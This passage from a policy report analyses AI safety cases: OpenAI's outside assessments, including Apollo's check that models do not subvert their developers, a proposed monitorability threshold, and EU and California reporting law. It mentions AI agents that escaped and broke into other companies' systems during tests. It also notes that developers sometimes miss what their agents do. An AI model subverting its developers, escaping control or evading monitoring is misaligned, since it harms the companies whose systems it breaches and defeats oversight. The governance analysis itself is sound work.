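Transluce receives safety case documentation and will examine OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

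Apollo Research's task comes closest to checking a safety case. Its team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that models do not resort to subversion under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Together, these claims would reasonably outline an argument that OpenAI's models are not working against the company. Apollo can publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

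These are serious organisations with real access, and no law forced OpenAI to let them in. Thezvi complains that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as an employee, and that this is much less. The engagements are short, the assessors may talk only to certain people, and none of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalls asking colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over access that its chief executive had already promised in public.

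The missing task matters most for whether safety cases are used to make decisions, because an assessor can find that a test is well designed without learning whether a bad result would stop a run. OpenAI and Transluce intend to look at something similar in a second assessment in early 2027, which would include how evaluation results inform release decisions.

With that in mind, the five questions have these answers for the training cases.

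1. OpenAI means its staff to write each case before the run, and Altman says that they do so for the most important runs. If this is true, the timing is better than for any other AI safety case in this report. The published guidelines themselves came a month after the largest run had gone ahead.
2. The managers in charge of a run answer for its case, and at least three senior people should review it. The outside assessors arrived in November, too late to challenge the decisions of August and September.
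3. A model that recognises too many of its tests should block progress, and so should a single veto. The accounts of the guidelines give no figures, and OpenAI has not reported a case that failed.
4. Nobody outside can tell whether the deciders relied on a case. The stops they are known to have ordered had other causes.
5. Outsiders can read the guidelines and OpenAI's descriptions of its pauses. They cannot read a case. Transluce can, at least in part, but may not publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

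### Altman and Brockman's proposal for all developers

OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors apply comparable standards. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards in an essay that The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve. Under their proposal, developers would also have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

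The second principle would make something like a training safety case a condition of progress for the whole industry. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for weakening its promise to pause. The principle also answers that argument, because a careful company would lose less by waiting if its rivals had to wait too. In September, Altman had been more willing to act alone. He wrote that no amount of competitive pressure justified recklessness and that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports.

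OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to measure capability for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight is roughly equivalent to choosing the next word from eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI has published how its models' scores have changed over time. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* connects the proposal to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called for shared measures of progress.

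According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that different companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because developers use reinforcement learning largely to improve that kind of reasoning. A large run could make a model far more capable while barely changing its perplexity. A threshold based on perplexity alone would therefore miss the runs for which OpenAI wants safety cases, and the other evaluations would have to identify them. OpenAI's scores also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

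OpenAI suggests basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model. This is a sensible place to start, since the company's defence of its training runs depends heavily on monitoring. Brockman expects that reading a model's written reasoning will become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Under this threshold, a developer that could no longer follow what its model was doing would have to stop or find another way to monitor it.

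Altman and Brockman accept that applying the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, but they do not say whose. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint standards body for early 2027. It could make these judgments, but its members would be judging themselves and one another. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

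## Safety reports required by law

Europe and California require the largest AI developers to document the risks of their most capable models, and can penalise those that don't. A legal duty could make these documents matter more, because a regulator may act on what it reads. It could also leave them to a compliance department that has no contact with the engineers. The European rules are meant to prevent this by forbidding a developer to go ahead with a model whose risks it has not judged acceptable. California mostly requires developers to publish information.

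### What the European report must argue

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

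A developer that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must write a Safety and Security Model Report. The most important part, "Reasons for proceeding", must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. Together with the required test results, this section is in effect a safety case.

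Every report must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers and explains which it considers acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. Suppose the company in the ransomware example decides that fewer than 10% of novices should succeed with the model's help. Its trial, in which all twenty volunteers failed, shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%, so the company has not shown that the rate is below its limit. To show that the rate is below 5%, which would leave a reasonable margin, it would need a trial in which all of 59 volunteers failed.

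The rules on evidence address some of the selective reporting that Bowen and colleagues found. The developer must report all results relevant to a risk, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones.

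The Code also allows a developer to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, by adding safeguards and by restricting or withholding the model where necessary, and then reassess the model. On paper, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which in some circumstances allows the company to continue without showing that its model is safe. But the developer chooses the criteria, so a company that sets lenient ones will rarely have to stop. Unlike ALARP, the rule requires no further precautions once the risk is acceptable.

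### When the report is due and who reads it

The developer must finish a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the European market. By then it must also give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must still send its reasons for proceeding on time.

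The AI Office does not have to approve the report, however. An AI developer could send it on the morning of the launch, whereas a nuclear operator may need its regulator's agreement before starting a reactor.

The report arrives even later relative to internal deployment. The stopping rule covers development and internal use, and developers must run lighter tests at points they choose. The report must also describe how they have used the model, including to build or supervise other models. But the AI Office may not read this description until employees have been using the model for months.

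Developers must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification, such as an incident, a near miss, or one of the conditions they listed in advance. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. If they deliberately change a model in a way that calls for an update, they must finish the update before releasing the change. These rules come close to requiring a living safety case.

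The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Developers must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken their safeguards. This lets a developer admit a near miss to the regulator without revealing it to criminals, though its lawyers may still want to soften the admission.

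### Less work for small firms and familiar models

Small and medium-sized developers may write a less detailed report if they lack the staff for a full one. Company size is a poor guide to risk, since a start-up with forty employees could release a model as dangerous as Google's. However, the Code relaxes only the level of detail required, and small developers can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

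A better form of proportionality applies to models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer already understands well. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of nothing else that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The developer still has to write a report and justify the comparison, but can skip outside evaluators, the published summary and the six-monthly updates.

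This saves effort where a second full assessment would probably reveal little. Its weakness is that the model used for comparison may not have gone through the new assessment itself. Any model already on the market when the experts published the Code in July 2025 can qualify if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer can then rely on a record of use without disaster instead of an analysis, as happened with the Nimrod.

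Developers can also proceed without outside evaluators if they search early and find no qualified ones, but they must then account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In September a spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

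By early December the Commission had used only the mildest of these powers, requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release.

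On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their models' break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A developer with a legal duty to update its report cannot add an incident it has not noticed, and Anthropic took about three months to notice one of its own.

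The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

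The dispute may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a laboratory's internal work. The Act has exemptions for research, and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers disagree about the Act's scope, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the exemptions cover these tests, the Commission will have little power over the stage at which the models broke into other companies' systems.

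### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is much less demanding. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

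These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers do not have to argue that the risk is acceptable, and the law does not specify any result that would prevent a release.

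The duty to follow its own framework is the requirement most likely to affect a company's decisions. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model without a certain safeguard, it can face a penalty for breaking that promise. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

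Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a redaction was justified.

In California, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The state therefore receives information about internal models regularly and not only at release, but it does not receive the arguments themselves.

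The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that ran two tests and published only the one its model passed might break this rule. But vague statements are harder to prove false, so the rule may also encourage companies to be vague.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be about fifteen times as much.

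### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet these laws and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own practice. The Governance Framework is OpenAI's safety framework for California and the public summary of its framework for Europe, where the Code also gives the AI Office access to the full version.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
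|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does not depend on legal computing thresholds | Models that meet the legal definitions, once deployed externally and in some cases internally |
| Thresholds | High and Critical, each with a stage by which safeguards must be ready | Three tiers, with no list of the safeguards each requires |
| Who decides | Safety staff advise, leadership decides, a board committee oversees | Refers readers to the Preparedness Framework; an Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk for EU purposes |

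In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work because its model Astra might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. A regulator who had read only the legal document could not have predicted the pause. That document describes much the same ability as Tier 3, for example a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, but it does not specify what OpenAI must do, or when, if a model reaches that tier. Astra was also not yet on sale, and the document covers some internally deployed models only for the risk that they get around oversight.

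OpenAI's wording is also looser than the Code's in places. Under the Code, developers "will ensure" that independent outsiders evaluate a model unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI says it "may solicit" input from outside experts. The Code requires an update every six months unless the model has not changed, while OpenAI considers one unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially changed". The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, but OpenAI gives none and calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing beforehand. The published text is only a summary, so the full version may be stricter.

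OpenAI could sensibly keep two documents because regulators in California and Brussels use different definitions from its engineers, and it would be foolish to rewrite engineering rules every time a legislature changed a threshold. The tiers in the document for regulators seem to be translated from the Preparedness Framework, since their descriptions of cyberattacks closely match its High and Critical levels. OpenAI also publishes the framework, so it isn't hiding its own rules.

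A critic would point out that OpenAI's legal document doesn't say which finding leads to which action or who can order it, the details that matter most for a decision. OpenAI's legal staff oversee the process for updating the document. Because OpenAI has named it as its framework for California, the penalty for breaking one's own framework applies to the document's looser promises. OpenAI could break a stricter promise in its Preparedness Framework without incurring that penalty, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply.

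The Frontier Governance Framework is probably an honest but partial translation. The same safety advisers appear in both documents, and OpenAI says it records why a model's risks are acceptable and when that reasoning would fail, as the Code requires. The AI Office could test this by asking for the material executives saw before approving Astra's release and comparing it with the Model Report. If the two describe the risk differently, the report did not inform the decision.

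### What an auditor would check

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on safety documents that developers write themselves. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo audits as well. The usefulness of an audit depends on whether the auditor checks that a company has followed its document or that the document's argument is sound.

An auditor could easily confirm that OpenAI has a framework, published it on time and reviews it every year. The auditor could also confirm that OpenAI complied with the sentence saying it "may" consult outside experts, because it would comply even if it consulted none. Checking the safety argument would cost more, because the auditor would need people able to judge whether the tests could have detected a dangerous model, and two competent auditors might disagree.

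Checking whether a developer followed its own framework has some value, because it would catch a company that skipped tests it had promised to run. But Britain's railway auditors also checked compliance with documents, and they seldom questioned whether the documents were adequate. If an audit covered only compliance with the developer's own framework, developers that had promised less would pass more easily.

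Samwald and colleagues separate these two kinds of check in the annual review that the Code requires. The developer must assess whether its framework is adequate for its models and, separately, whether it has followed that framework. These are the right questions, but the developer answers them itself.

### Whether regulators should have a standard document

Regulators have good reasons to want a standard format. California's legislators found that some developers' voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient, and concluded that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". If every report has a section comparing results with and without safeguards, a missing comparison is obvious. The AI Office also has limited expert help. Its scientific panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. They can review more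 reports if they don't have to search each one for the same facts.

A company that writes a standard document may answer the regulator's questions but not its engineers'. Lord Cullen heard much the same about British railway companies, which wrote safety cases mainly to comply. Companies can now start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the European Code. The template could help a small company that doesn't know where to begin, but a careless company could fill in every heading without learning anything about its model.

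Regulators sometimes ask better questions than developers do. OpenAI's engineers might have given little attention to manipulation if Europe had not put it on the list of required risks. But a team worried about an odd behaviour that fits none of the four required risks has less reason to write it up, although under the Code developers are also supposed to look for other risks.

Ziosi and colleagues list both regulatory compliance and internal decision-making among the uses of risk management, so the two need not conflict. A reasonable compromise would be for regulators to prescribe which results, samples and incidents every developer must report, and to let developers present their argument in whatever form their own executives use. The Code partly does this. It also requires developers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and show them to the AI Office on request,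 which guards against safety that exists only on paper better than another required section in the report would. However, developers may wait to gather this material until the AI Office asks.

After four months of enforcement, nobody outside the companies and the Commission knows whether the AI Office has found a Model Report inadequate, or whether writing one has delayed a release. The Commission had imposed no sanctions over the break-ins by early December, and it is unclear whether it would recall a popular American model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Bloomberg expects the investigations to increase tension with the United States, and that civil-society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

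### The five questions for the European report

1. The developer must complete its assessment before release and have its reasons ready by launch day. That is early enough to affect the release, but often too late to affect internal use.
2. The developer writes the report. Independent evaluators usually test the model, but the Code does not require them to review the whole argument. The AI Office can challenge it, most likely after the launch.
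3. A finding that the risks are unacceptable must stop the developer until it has reduced them. The developer decides what counts as unacceptable, though it has to justify its criteria.
4. The report must explain how the company made its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The AI Office can check this explanation against the company's records. A developer that had already made up its mind could still write a plausible one.
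5. The AI Office can see almost everything and ask for more. Everyone else gets a summary at most, and has to trust that the AI Office has read the rest.
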